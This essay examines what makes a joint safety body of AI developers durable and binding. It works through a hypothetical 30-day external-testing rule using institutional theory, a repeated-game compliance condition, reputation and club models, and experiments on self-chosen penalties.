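# What makes a joint safety body of AI companies last and bind its members

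## How to tell a working institution from a paper framework

A joint safety body is an organisation through which competing AI developers set, test or enforce shared safety practices. Stockbrokers, accountants and nuclear plant operators have long had similar organisations, in which rivals write rules for one another. Some of these organisations changed how their members work, while others mostly produced documents. AI companies are newer to this. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the industry group's member firms signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities in their models, threats to them and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models), reportedly also plan a Standards Authority for Frontier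 AI and hope to launch it by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays press reports of this plan without independent confirmation.

Industry bodies come in three main types, which differ in who belongs and in what happens to members who break the rules. A self-regulatory organisation makes rules for firms in its industry and punishes those that break them, sometimes with statutory powers and under a government agency's supervision. One example is FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms and was the three AI companies' model. A standards organisation publishes technical specifications and mostly relies on buyers, insurers and lawmakers to require them, so a company that ignores a standard risks its sales more than its membership. A professional association admits individuals, such as doctors or engineers, and can expel them for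 misconduct. Expulsion is a severe penalty if the right to practise depends on membership but otherwise has little effect.

### One rule, two outcomes

Suppose the members of a joint body agree that every developer will give each new model to outside testers 30 days before release. This rule is hypothetical, though the planned Authority would reportedly set standards for testing before release.

Suppose the joint body publishes its rule on external testing on its website, and each company appoints someone to be responsible for it. One member then hears that a rival will launch in two weeks. It gives the testers nine days with a slightly older version of the model, launches, and announces that independent experts examined the system. The joint body doesn't know when the testers' access began because it doesn't collect that date. The testers know but don't report it because they want the company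 to hire them again. The body's annual report says that all members remain committed to external testing.

In a working institution, product managers plan for the 30-day testing period as they would for a security review. The company tells the joint body when access began, and an employee there checks that the testers had the model the company will actually sell and records both facts. When the largest member asks for an exemption, the staff refuse, and the member launches three weeks late. Companies still schedule the 30 days years later, after the people who wrote the rule have left for other jobs.

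The rule is worded the same way in both stories. In the first, the members have a paper framework, meaning published commitments or a formal organisation that don't change how members behave. In the second, they have an institution, meaning a set of rules and roles that people routinely follow and expect others to follow, whoever holds office. The refusal of the exemption shows authority, which is the ability to get a member to obey a decision it didn't want. Durability is an arrangement's ability to keep working after its founders, first funders or original circumstances have gone.

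### Why paper frameworks are so common

In *Leadership in Administration* (1957), the sociologist Philip Selznick treated an ordinary organisation as a tool that people design to reach a goal and drop when they find a better one. It becomes an institution when they "infuse" it "with value beyond the technical requirements of the task at hand", usually because it has come to meet personal and group needs. According to AcaWiki's online summary of the book, his test is expendability, meaning whether participants will discard the structure once it becomes less efficient. If a government laboratory offered AI companies the same tests as the joint body for free, members who saw the body as a tool would leave at once, while members whose engineers had built careers and friendships around it would probably hesitate.

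That hesitation keeps a body alive without keeping it useful. In *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968), the political scientist Samuel Huntington took up Selznick's idea and gave the awkward example of the Townsend Movement, an American campaign for old-age pensions. Its people split between those loyal to the original cause and those who put the organisation first. A safety body can split the same way, and if the second camp wins, the members end up maintaining the organisation "even at the loss of the organization's central mission", a phrase Huntington took from a study of the movement.

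Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that the drift can start on the first day. Theories of their time held that organisations acquire departments, procedures and job titles to coordinate complex work. Meyer and Rowan added that organisations also adopt structures because society regards them as the mark of a responsible organisation, and one without them looks negligent to courts, insurers, investors and its own staff. Adopting them brings legitimacy (the belief of insiders and outsiders that the organisation is a proper body with a right to act), whether or not the structures have any practical effect. The paper's examples include No Smoking signs, which a company needs on the wall "regardless of their enforcement", and econometric forecasts that nobody reads or believes, but that reassure investors and give managers something to point to when a plan fails.

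A structure that suits outsiders rarely fits the daily work. The organisation could refuse the structure, cut itself off from the outside, admit that the rules don't match the work, or promise to reform later, but Meyer and Rowan found drawbacks in each. The stable solution is what they called decoupling, in which the organisation keeps its formal rules, does the work as it must, and doesn't connect the two. Inspection then becomes a threat, since close checking "merely makes public a record of inefficiency and inconsistency". Managers therefore keep inspection rare or ceremonial, and everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith. Outside boards, accrediting agencies and government departments also accept credentials at face value, because trusting a category is easier than checking a case. The missing date in the first story about the 30-day rule is decoupling of this kind,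 which can happen without anyone meaning harm.

Meyer and Rowan also expected institutions to be more ceremonial where their output is hard to inspect. Customers and governments can inspect a car and discredit a bad one, but they can't judge a high-school graduate nearly as well, so schools rely on certificates and confidence. Safety testing of AI models is closer to schooling, because nobody can easily tell from a finished product whether 30 days of outside testing made it safer than nine would have. If the theory is right, a joint AI body will tend towards ceremony unless somebody deliberately arranges for inspection.

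The paper is theoretical, though. It consists of six propositions with illustrations, many from schools and hospitals, and ends with a list of studies that others might carry out. Meyer and Rowan also did not think ceremony was fraud, because people who publicly commit themselves to a structure often work hard behind the scenes to make it work. The two sociologists declined to judge whether decoupled organisations serve society worse in the long run.

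Later interviews support the point that a gap between policy and practice doesn't require bad intent. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. Firms under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where responses arose locally, without coordination across the firm, some gaps were intentional and others emerged without a plan. A developer that misses the 30-day deadline may have decided to cheat, or its product team in another city may never have heard of the rule. A fine deals with cheating, but when a team doesn't know the rule, someone has to contact them.

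So far decoupling has meant a rule that people don't carry out. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) reconsidered the concept for organisations under growing pressure to align their policies with their practices. They distinguished a second kind, in which people carry out the rule faithfully but it doesn't serve its purpose. For example, every developer might hand over its model 30 days before launch, as required, but the testers run a set of questions that models learned to pass two years ago, or they find a serious flaw and no one at the company is responsible for acting on it. An audit of the dates would show perfect compliance. This kind is worse for a safety body because better record-keeping exposes only the first.

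### What strength consists of

Huntington defined institutions as "stable, valued, recurring patterns of behavior", and proposed measuring how far an organisation has become an institution by its adaptability, complexity, autonomy and coherence. He wrote about parties and governments in developing countries, but drew freely on examples from charities, churches and companies.

Huntington developed adaptability further than his other marks of a working institution. He measured it by three kinds of age: years of existence, how many times one generation of leaders has handed over to the next, and how many times the organisation has survived a change in its main function. The YMCA, for example, began as an evangelical mission to young single men arriving in industrial cities. When that need faded, it moved into general services and admitted Catholics, Jews, women and older people. Huntington thought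 the first challenge was the hardest. He suggested that an organisation with a 50 per cent chance of adjusting to the first might have a 75 per cent chance with the second, 87.5 with the third and 93.75 with the fourth. These figures illustrate a hunch and aren't based on data. He also guessed that a hundred-year-old organisation is perhaps a hundred times likelier than a one-year-old to survive the next year. That can't be literally right, because it would give the one-year-old at most a 1 per cent chance. It is more believable that older organisations are likelier to survive by some smaller margin, which would put any body founded in the 2020s at a disadvantage.

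Huntington considered an organisation autonomous if its interests and values could be distinguished from those of the groups around it. A joint body that simply expresses what its biggest funder wants has no autonomy. He defined coherence as agreement among the active members about what the organisation is for and how to settle disputes that fall within that purpose, and he observed that rapid growth in membership tends to weaken it. An AI safety body needs most of the industry to join for its rules to matter, but it may lose coherence if it admits everybody quickly.

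Complexity, the number and variety of an organisation's parts, is a poor sign for an outsider to rely on. Huntington reasoned that an organisation with many units and purposes can lose one and carry on. But Meyer and Rowan expect organisations to build elaborate structures for show. Six working groups and an advisory council would fit either account.

More recent work in political science started from Latin American constitutions and laws that looked fine on paper. Levitsky and Murillo split institutional strength into enforcement and stability, and argued that institutions vary widely on both. An institution can be strong on one and weak on the other. In the 1990s, for instance, Latin American governments that wanted more flexible labour markets left their labour laws in place but enforced them less strictly, which is partly why the laws were stable.

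With a third colleague the same two scholars then added the question of how much a rule asks for in the first place. Brinks, Levitsky and Murillo (2019), in *Understanding Institutional Weakness*, defined the strength of an institution, S, as the distance between the outcome with the institution (io) and the outcome that would have occurred without it (po):

S = io − po

Invented numbers for the 30-day rule show the difference. Without the rule, developers would give testers 10 days. The rule requires 30, and members give 22 on average, so S is 12 days, or 60 per cent of the 20 extra days the rule aimed for. A less ambitious body requires 12 days and its members comply fully, but S is only 2 days. Judged by compliance alone, the second body looks better. Brinks and colleagues chose the absolute measure because it credits the first body with achieving six times as much, though they concede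 that widespread shortfall can make people cynical and weaken support for a rule.

Under their scheme, an institution can be weak in three ways. People may ignore the rule. The people it constrains may keep rewriting it. Ecuador adopted a two-term limit in 2008, voted in 2015 to abolish term limits from 2021, and then voted to restore them under the next president, and each change suited whoever was in charge. Or the rule may be insignificant, meaning that everybody obeys it but it doesn't change their behavior. Some rules are designed to be insignificant. Peru's 1993 constitution created a tribunal with the power to strike down laws, but the legislature then required six of the seven judges to agree. It had appointed all seven, and any two could protect the government. A joint safety body would have the same defect if its board consisted of seven member companies and needed six votes to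 find a violation, because the accused company and one ally could block the finding.

### Five tests

The five tests below combine ideas from these scholars, none of whom wrote a checklist for an industry safety body. Nobody has validated the tests against a sample of real organisations, but an outsider with access to records could apply them.

1. Members' practice has changed. The evidence is a comparison: how many days testers had before the rule and after it, and how many they get from developers that never joined. Because of the second kind of decoupling, it also has to include what the testers found and whether any release changed as a result.
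2. Staff run a repeated written procedure. Somebody whose job it is logs each model, and the logging continues when that person leaves. Meyer and Rowan's organisations avoid precisely this sort of routine contact between the rule and the work.
3. A powerful member has obeyed an unwelcome decision. Discipline for small members proves little. Brinks and colleagues note that anticorruption laws in Latin America for decades tended to catch government rivals and officials already out of power. Payment of a penalty isn't obedience either. A French law of 2000 required parties to field equal numbers of men and women, and the larger parties paid the fine and carried on, one conservative leader explaining that "We prefer to pay fines than lose elections!"
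4. Money and information do not depend on one member's goodwill. This is Huntington's autonomy in a form that an accountant could check. Work on Argentina's Supreme Court, which Brinks and colleagues cite, shows what happens without it: judges whose tenure was insecure sided with the president early in the term and, as it ran out, shifted towards whoever they expected to come next. Testers who rely on a single developer for contracts and model access face a similar temptation.
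5. The body has survived a shock, such as the departure of its founders, the exit of a large member or a scandal. Huntington allowed that fierce conflict can sometimes do the work of many quiet years, though he thought such cases rare.

A young body may not have had occasion to pass the third and fifth tests, in which case its authority and durability are unknown rather than absent. Brinks and colleagues similarly point out that when nobody has yet wanted to break a rule, its strength can't be observed until circumstances change.

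### Two hard cases

The first case is a dormant body, which still exists formally and has met every year for 40 years but produces little or nothing. It would score well on Huntington's measure of age, and Meyer and Rowan can explain its long life, since outsiders go on supporting an organisation that looks right. It passes the fifth test and possibly the fourth, because an idle office costs little and no single member has to sustain it. It also has a repeated procedure of sorts, since it meets and keeps minutes. But it fails the first and third tests, because members' practice hasn't changed and no powerful member has ever obeyed it. The case shows that two of the other tests need tightening. The procedure must affect what members do, and a shock should count only if the body was asking something of its members at the time, because nobody has a reason to abolish a body that demands nothing.

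A safety body with only a charter and a bank account is a paper framework until someone activates its rules, but it may still be useful to a future government or a frightened industry. Brinks and colleagues point to research in which activating long-idle rules became an important source of change.

The opposite case is a body that lasts three years, gets every developer to build the 30-day window into its release calendar, and closes. It passes the first two tests, perhaps the third, and fails the fifth, but it would be unreasonable to call it a failure. Brinks and colleagues suggest that the strongest institutions may be those that reshape norms so thoroughly that they "put themselves out of business", citing seatbelt and anti-littering laws in some places. People there might keep buckling up if the law disappeared, though Brinks and colleagues call this an open empirical question. The short-lived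 body changed conduct but didn't last, and a single score would hide one of those facts.

For AI, the closure would still be a worry, because testing rules have to change as the systems do. The habit of wearing a seatbelt never needs revision, and the American polio foundation that Huntington discusses had to decide whether to dissolve because medicine had beaten the disease. Thirty days and a given set of tests may suit this year's systems but be far too little for systems that act on their own for weeks. Developers who conscientiously kept the old habit would then slide into Bromley and Powell's second kind of decoupling, meeting every deadline with tests that were no longer adequate. Somebody has to be there to change the rule, with enough authority that the members follow the new one.

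## Theory: why rivals would keep a shared safety rule

Economists and sociologists explain differently why a company would follow a rule that slows it down while rivals try to overtake it. Economists compare what the company gains and loses by breaking the rule. Sociologists look at what employees regard as normal and proper, which may keep them from weighing those gains and losses at all. The economic explanation can be written as one line of algebra, and inspections, fines and expulsion each change one of its terms.

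### The condition for keeping a rule

The 30-day rule on outside testing again serves as the example, with time divided into periods, one for each model release. While every developer keeps the rule, each earns v per period. If the rule collapses, each earns a smaller amount, w, perhaps because customers trust all of them less. A developer that breaks the rule by launching without the tests gains an extra g in that period. The breach is detected with probability p. If it is, the developer pays a penalty, F, at once, and the rule collapses for good, so everyone earns w from the next period on. Otherwise, the rule continues. Companies also value later earnings less than current ones. A dollar in the next period is worth d dollars today, a dollar in the period after that is worth d², and so on, with d between 0 and 1.

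A developer that always keeps the rule earns v + dv + d²v and so on for ever, which adds up to:

v/(1 − d)

A developer that breaks the rule once and then goes back to keeping it expects:

v + g − pF + d[pw + (1 − p)v]/(1 − d)

The terms before the bracket are this period's earnings, less the expected penalty. The rest is the future, in which the developer earns w each period with probability p and v with probability 1 − p. Keeping the rule pays if the first total is at least as large as the second, and subtracting one from the other leaves:

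g ≤ p[F + d(v − w)/(1 − d)]

The left side is the gain that tempts a developer to break the rule. The right side is the chance of detection multiplied by the total loss if caught, which is the penalty now plus the higher earnings lost in every later period. If one breach isn't profitable, a series of them isn't either, because the developer faces the same choice each time.

Suppose g is 10, v − w is 2 and there is no penalty. If d is 0.9, the lost future is worth 0.9 × 2/0.1, or 18. Multiplying this by the chance of detection gives the first two rows below. The other rows show a less patient developer, whose lost future is worth only 8.

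| d | p | F | Right-hand side | Does the rule hold against g = 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 9 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 10.8 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 4.8 | No |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 8 | No |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 8.7 | about 10 | Yes |

Slightly better detection is enough to keep patient developers following the rule. Even perfect detection fails with impatient developers, because they value the gain from a breach more than the future benefits they would lose. They comply only if the penalty is about 8.7 or more.

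A race changes both sides of the condition. In an ordinary market, launching a month early brings an extra month of sales. But if developers believe that the first to reach some level of capability will gain a permanent lead, a month might decide who gets it, and g becomes very large. If g were 100, with p at 0.6 and d at 0.9, the penalty would have to be about 149. Few companies would agree to that, and it's unclear who could collect it from a company that had already won.

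The same belief lowers d, because d includes the chance that there will be a next period of the same kind. Suppose a developer weights the next period at 0.9 but sees a one-in-nine chance that the race will be over by then. Its effective d is 0.9 × 8/9, or 0.8, and a rule that held without a penalty now needs one.

The model assumes that nobody accuses an honest developer by mistake and that each company acts as one person, although Crilly and colleagues' interviews suggest that some breaches happen because a product team never heard of the rule. It counts harm to the public only if that harm reduces the company's earnings. The threat of collapse may also not be credible. After a breach, the other developers would still be better off with the rule than without it, so they have every reason to forgive. A developer that expects forgiveness has only the penalty to fear, which reduces the condition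 to g ≤ pF. With p at 0.6, the penalty has to be at least about 16.7, however patient the developers are.

Even when the condition holds, companies may never start following the rule. In game theory, an equilibrium is a pattern of conduct in which nobody gains by being the only one to change. Greif and Laitin (2004) point out in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change* that repeated games usually have many equilibria for the same payoffs. If every developer expects the others to skip the tests, each does best by skipping them too. The condition therefore shows whether a rule could survive, but it doesn't explain why companies would come to expect compliance.

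### What companies lose when a rule collapses

The gap between v and w could come from a reputation that companies share. Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1993) models how such reputations arise. In each period a customer meets a supplier and decides whether to trust it with a valuable task or a lesser one, where cheating would do less damage. Some suppliers are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest are opportunists, who weigh today's gain from cheating against tomorrow's loss of trust. The customer may discover that a supplier has cheated before. Otherwise the supplier's record looks clean, and the customer has to judge it by how the group as a whole behaves.

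In the simplest version, opportunists stay honest if the gain from cheating is smaller than the chance of exposure times the discounted value of being trusted. The condition for the 30-day rule has the same form. But the value of a clean record also depends on how other suppliers behave. As an invented example, 30 per cent of suppliers are always honest, 10 per cent always cheat and 60 per cent are opportunists. Nine in ten suppliers stay in business from one period to the next, and customers discover past cheating half the time. By Tirole's formulas, if opportunists behave honestly, about 94 per cent of suppliers with clean records are trustworthy. If opportunists cheat, about 44 per cent are. Customers who want at least even odds will trust clean records in the first case and ignore them in the second, which leaves opportunists with no reason to keep their records clean. Either situation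 can therefore persist in an otherwise identical market.

Tirole then added a one-period shock in which the gain from cheating is so large that all the opportunists cheat. Under certain conditions, trust never comes back. Those who cheated have less reputation left to protect, so they keep cheating. Newcomers have done nothing wrong, but customers can't tell them from old cheats nobody caught, and distrust them all for some time. If that time is long enough, the newcomers also do better by cheating, and customers distrust the next generation too. In the same model, a one-period crackdown has no lasting effect. Tirole presented this as an example and had no general proof that corruption rises more easily than it falls.

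One season of rushed releases could damage AI developers' shared reputation in this way, though Tirole's model fits them only loosely. The model assumes a large population of suppliers, and its long-run result depends on customers being unable to recognise a newcomer. Frontier developers are few and famous, so customers would notice a new one. Tirole also observed that a group's reputation would play no role if outsiders could see each member's past conduct perfectly. After an accident, customers might blame the company responsible and move to its rivals. The rivals would suffer only if outsiders couldn't check whether they had tested their models any better, which was roughly the situation of nuclear plant operators.

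In Tirole's car-factory example, buyers don't know who assembled their car, so they can't punish a careless worker, but the manufacturer can fire one. A joint safety body could likewise expel a developer that broke the rules, but only if it can detect breaches that customers can't. Tirole notes that if a group can't observe its own members either, none of them has a reason to protect the group's reputation.

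Expulsion hurts a company only if membership is worth having. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) treats voluntary programmes as clubs, and its main case is ISO 14001, a private standard for environmental management. A club good is one that the club can withhold from outsiders and that one member can use without leaving less for the others. Cleaner air benefits everybody, including companies that did nothing for it, so each company is tempted to let others pay for it. But a club can reserve its good name for members. In *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, Prakash and Potoski describe a bargain in which members bear the costs of producing a public benefit and in return share in the club's brand reputation.

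For an AI safety body, v would then include whatever customers, insurers or governments give only to members. That amount will differ between companies. Prakash and Potoski expect a firm's view of the costs and benefits to depend on its economic and political surroundings and on its own characteristics. A developer that sells to hospitals may get contracts because it is a member, while one that gives its model away to hobbyists probably gets nothing.

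Companies might also keep a voluntary rule because they fear a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) compares this to a monopolist that deters competitors by making it less profitable to enter its market. In the paper's model, consumers can enter politics and press for regulation, but doing so takes resources. Firms improve their conduct beforehand, enough that a campaign for a law is no longer worth the trouble.

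Suppose a law would force developers to test for 30 days, the public values each day at 1, and a campaign for the law would cost 12. If developers do no testing, the law is worth 30 to the public and the campaign goes ahead. If they already test for 18 days, the law adds only 12 days, so the public gains nothing after paying for the campaign. Developers therefore have a reason to offer 18 days but no more. In this example, the voluntary rule falls short of the law by as much as the campaign would cost, so anything that makes political action cheaper makes the voluntary rule stricter. Maxwell and colleagues looked for this effect in data on toxic chemical releases, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that firms reduced their releases where the threat was greater. However, the measure is indirect, and people who join conservation groups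 may also put pressure on companies in other ways.

Fear of regulation makes a company keep a rule only while the law is possible but undecided. If politicians rule the law out, the collapse of the voluntary rule hurts developers less and w rises towards v. If they will pass it regardless, good behaviour no longer brings any benefit. Fear of regulation can also lead the companies best able to comply to do less. Maxwell points out in *Self-regulation and Regulatory Discretion* that a firm with low compliance costs reveals them by doing a lot voluntarily and may become a target for strict enforcement if regulation passes, so it may prefer to act like the rest of the industry. A developer that could easily manage 60 days of testing therefore has a reason to say that 30 is hard.

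A voluntary agreement also does not prove that the government was about to act. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, considers programmes in which the government offers firms modest technical help and good publicity for meeting environmental goals. Earlier work treated these programmes as a cheap way to avoid clumsy regulation. In Lyon's more general model, they may instead be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has made a tax impossible.

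Some reasons for restraint have little to do with the public interest. Innes and Sam (2008) list several that other economists have proposed for voluntary pollution cuts, including fewer inspections, less legal liability and protection against boycotts. Companies may also cut pollution to bring about tighter standards that raise their rivals' costs. A large AI developer could support a rule requiring 30 days of testing for that reason, since it can spread the expense over far more customers than a start-up can. It would follow the rule, so its motive would be hard to detect from its conduct.

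### What open membership invites

A club can harm its own reputation by letting in anyone who applies. Without strict entry rules or penalties, it tends to attract the members with the most to hide. This problem is called adverse selection. It also occurs in insurance, where the people who expect to make a claim are the most eager to buy a policy.

If membership of a safety body brings a developer 5 a year in extra business and keeping its rules costs 3, an honest member gains 2. A member that ignores the rules gains the full 5, so the scheme appeals most to companies that don't intend to comply. As more of them join, customers learn that membership means little and stop paying extra for it. Once membership brings in less than 3, honest companies lose money by staying, and those with good records of their own have the most reason to leave. The companies that remain are worse on average than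 the ones that founded the scheme.

If the body has the powers in the last row of the table above, a 0.6 chance of detecting a breach and a penalty of 8.7, the expected penalty is about 5.2. A company that plans to ignore the rules would then lose 0.2 a year by joining, while an honest company would still gain 2. So a penalty can improve a scheme even if it is never imposed, because it discourages companies that plan to break the rules from applying. Screening applicants could have the same effect if the body can tell in advance which ones would comply. Finding out whether this kind of unravelling happens in practice requires data, such as the records of the chemical industry's safety programme.

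A stricter rule tends to attract fewer members. In *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash studied voluntary programmes run by the US Environmental Protection Agency and found a tension between attracting members and upholding standards, which they consider inherent in all clubs. The total benefit depends on how many companies join and how much each has to do. If developers would give testers 10 days anyway, a 30-day rule that only three out of eight accept adds 60 days of testing per round of releases, while a 12-day rule that all eight accept adds 16. But the five developers that reject the 30-day rule still give testers only 10 days, and if they are the reckless ones, the total is a poor measure of the risk.

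Some companies may want to do the right thing, provided that others do too. *Morally Motivated Self-Regulation* models people whose altruism is reciprocal and grows stronger the closer they are socially and economically. They still tend to leave the work to others. In this model, organisations that award labels or certificates increase self-regulation, but only up to the level that unconditional altruists would reach on their own. Organisations that enforce rules increase it further, so penalties are useful even among people of goodwill. For-profit enforcers are more aggressive than nonprofit ones.

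### Imitation, professional norms and legitimacy

In all of these models, a company knows roughly what it would gain by breaking a rule, but real managers often don't. They may have no good idea how much a safety test reduces risk or what customers would pay for it, and they still have to decide whether to adopt it.

*The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) describes three pressures that make organisations in the same line of work more alike. Coercive pressure comes from governments and others an organisation depends on. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy one another when their goals or technology are uncertain. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members learn the same methods and carry them from one employer to the next. None of these requires the new practice to work better than the old one. A new developer might adopt 30 days of testing because a government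 customer insists, because every respected rival does it, or because its head of safety learned to do it in a previous job.

Imitation can spread a safety rule even to companies that, by economists' reckoning, would gain nothing from keeping it. But a developer under pressure both to look responsible and to launch quickly may copy only the rule's outward form. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* reviews research finding that such conflicting demands lead to decoupling. Professional norms look more promising than imitation because the engineers who hold them also do the work. They may object when a manager cuts a test short, and they can work elsewhere.

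Whether companies accept a rule from a joint body depends on the body's legitimacy. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995), a synthesis of earlier research, distinguishes three forms. Legitimacy is pragmatic when an audience supports an organisation because doing so serves the audience's own interests. It is moral when the audience judges that the organisation does the right thing. It is cognitive when people understand the organisation easily and take it for granted, so they hardly think of alternatives.

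A safety body needs support from several audiences, which may support it for different reasons. Member companies might back it because it keeps regulators away, but this pragmatic legitimacy could end with the next election. The public might regard the same arrangement as a cartel and deny it moral legitimacy. Cognitive legitimacy should be the hardest to lose, because people who take a body for granted aren't evaluating it. It would also take time to build, and even a dormant body can have it. Suchman treats gaining, maintaining and repairing legitimacy as separate tasks, so a body that won members over at its launch may still handle its first scandal badly.

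### Rules that strengthen or undermine themselves

Greif and Laitin tried to join the two traditions. They kept the economists' requirement that following the rule be each person's best choice given what others do, but dropped the assumption that people know all the payoffs and constantly recalculate them.

Greif and Laitin give three reasons why people keep following an established rule while conditions change around them. First, people can't observe everything that affects their rivals' choices, so a known rule is their best guide to what those rivals will do. Second, their attention is limited, so they don't reopen every decision. Third, someone who sees that a new pattern would be better can't be sure that others will switch at the same time. The first reason also helps explain how companies come to expect compliance. Greif and Laitin draw on a result by Kalai and Lehrer, who showed that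 players can learn to predict one another and settle into an equilibrium if their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth". A published rule can supply that starting point, as long as developers think the others might mean it and then see them follow it.

The central idea in the paper is what Greif and Laitin call a quasi-parameter, a condition that people treat as fixed in the short run but that the institution itself slowly changes. The institution reinforces itself if these changes widen the range of circumstances in which people will follow the rule, and undermines itself if they narrow it. One of Greif and Laitin's examples is social security. Pensions help people live longer and reduce the need to have children for support in old age, so the ratio of old people to young rises and the expected payoff from the system falls. The institution still gets stronger, because more voters are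 old and political support for pensions grows.

Greif and Laitin also retell the political scientist Kathleen Thelen's comparison of the parties that dominated Sweden and Italy after the Second World War. The Swedish party kept its position through successful programmes, and when it finally lost an election it could recruit new supporters on its record. The Italian party relied on patronage and virtually collapsed once it was out of office and the scandals had become clear. A safety body that keeps its members by doing useful work is closer to the Swedish case than one that keeps them with favours or access to officials.

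In the condition for the 30-day rule, p, v, w and d could all be quasi-parameters. Years of testing might make evaluators better at noticing breaches, which would raise p. Testing might also prevent accidents so well that the public stops worrying, the threat of regulation fades, and developers have less to lose if the rule collapses.

A slow change of this kind can end in a sudden failure. Suppose g is 10, v − w is 2, d is 0.9 and there is no penalty. The chance of detection starts at 0.70 and falls by 0.03 a year because developers learn what inspectors look for. The right-hand side starts at 12.6 and drops to 10.44 after four years. Developers still have good reason to comply, and the annual reports look the same. In the fifth year it drops to 9.9, below g, and the rule stops being worth keeping. Greif and Laitin expect institutional change to look abrupt for this reason, and often to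 come with a crisis that reveals what had already changed. They would add that the breach may come even later, since nobody inside can observe these values. A body that wants to last therefore has to monitor the conditions that sustain compliance as well as compliance itself, for instance by planting deliberate errors to see whether its inspectors find them.

### Authority from governments and authority earned

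A joint body can get its power to impose a penalty from a government or from the companies themselves. In *Rethinking Private Authority*, Green (2014) calls these delegated and entrepreneurial authority. With delegated authority, states give a private organisation a task to carry out on their behalf. With entrepreneurial authority, a private organisation writes rules and has to get others to adopt them through persuasion, pressure or material benefits.

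Green summarised her evidence on environmental rules in The Regulatory Review. In a random sample of 152 international environmental agreements from 1902 to 2002, states delegated tasks to private actors throughout the period, but to a limited extent and under careful control. In a second dataset, which starts in 1950, private actors wrote their own rules mostly in the last two decades, and did so increasingly often. Green argues that states delegate when the powerful ones agree on what they want and a strong central institution can supervise the private agents, and that private actors are more likely to make the rules themselves when states disagree and no such institution exists.

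Two climate cases illustrate the difference. Large emitters, including the United States, Canada and Australia, favoured a market in carbon offsets, and under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism states gave private firms the job of monitoring the offset projects. The secretariat of the UN climate convention was there to oversee these firms. States could not agree on wider emissions trading, and with no agreement in place, two non-governmental organisations created the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a method for measuring and reporting companies' emissions. It became the standard method even though no state required it at the outset.

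Agreeing how to measure emissions is easier than agreeing to delay a product, so the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's success is limited evidence that a body can bind unwilling members. Green's account of Walmart is more relevant. The retailer set sustainability standards for more than 200 products, and suppliers that fall short lose its business. Walmart can back its earned authority with a heavy penalty because the suppliers can't do without it as a customer. A body that AI developers set up among themselves has no such power over them unless large customers agree to buy only from members in good standing.

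Expertise can partly make up for this. *A Theory of Private Authority*, Green's chapter on the general argument, describes expertise as a key source of legitimacy, and hence of consent, because it lets private actors offer something that others need. A safety body with the best testers in the field could become hard to ignore. But the developers already employ many of the best experts, and consent based on expertise lasts only while members can tolerate what the experts conclude. Delegated authority holds up better against a single powerful member, because resigning from the body doesn't cancel the statute, but it depends more on politicians, who can repeal it.

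### Where the theories disagree

Economists and sociologists make the same prediction in many cases, since a company complies whether it fears a penalty or takes the rule for granted. Their predictions differ when the incentive disappears. If a breach becomes impossible to detect, p is zero and the economic model predicts that every developer will break the rule immediately. Sociologists would expect many developers to keep following it for a while, particularly where trained professionals run the tests. Similarly, economists would expect a company with nothing to gain from a safety body to stay out, but DiMaggio and Powell would expect it to join once enough admired rivals have joined.

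The economic and sociological accounts differ most on penalties. In the economic model, a larger penalty always makes compliance more attractive, but one that is too small doesn't change behavior. With d at 0.8, p at 0.6 and g at 10, a fine of 2 raises the right-hand side only from 4.8 to 6, so a self-interested developer would still break the rule. Sociologists would expect the effect to depend on who imposes the fine and what members think it means. A small fine from a body that members respect might be enough, because their staff and customers would take it as a sign that they did something wrong. If the body lacks legitimacy, members may treat the same fine as the price of skipping the tests, as the French parties did with theirs under the law on equal numbers of men and women. A heavier fine might then improve their paperwork but not their testing. An experiment can check whether a fine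 too small to matter financially makes people comply more or less. If it does either, the economic model must be missing something.

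## Experiments on penalties, voluntary membership and paid auditors

The economic model could go wrong in other places besides the token fine. It starts with a penalty already in place, but rivals founding a new body must first agree to penalties on themselves and then find someone who will report honestly on them. Economists have tested both steps with real money, in laboratories and in several hundred Indian factories.

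### Penalties that people choose

Political theorists often assume that people won't keep a promise they are strongly tempted to break unless an outside authority enforces it. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested this assumption on groups that shared a resource where, as in a fishery, whatever one member takes is gone for the others. The conference version of the paper cites fishers, irrigators and herders who watch one another and punish offenders without outside help.

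In laboratory experiments, some groups could talk, some could fine each other at their own expense, and some could do both. Talking helped even though promises weren't binding. Fines without talk did little good, because members used up the gains in punishing each other. Groups that talked and then adopted their own penalty system did best, and seldom had to use it. These groups may have been more cooperative to begin with, so choosing their own system may not explain all of their success. Still, the result supports letting developers negotiate the penalty for breaking the 30-day rule rather than giving them a schedule of fines drafted by someone else.

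Nobody in those groups could leave for a group without fines. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach gave people that choice in an experiment published in *Science* in 2006. They used a public goods game, in which each player decides how much money to put into a common pool, and the experimenter enlarges the pool and divides it equally. The group earns the most if everybody pays in, but each player earns more by keeping their own money and taking a share of everyone else's.

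The 84 participants played in groups of 12 for 30 rounds. At the start of each round, every player chose between a version of the game with penalties and one without. Each player then received 20 tokens and could contribute to a pool shared with the others in the same version. The experimenters multiplied each pool by 1.6 and split it among the players in that version. In the version with penalties, players then saw what the others had contributed and received a second allowance of 20 tokens, which they could use to penalize or reward them. Each token spent either took three tokens from another player or gave that player one.

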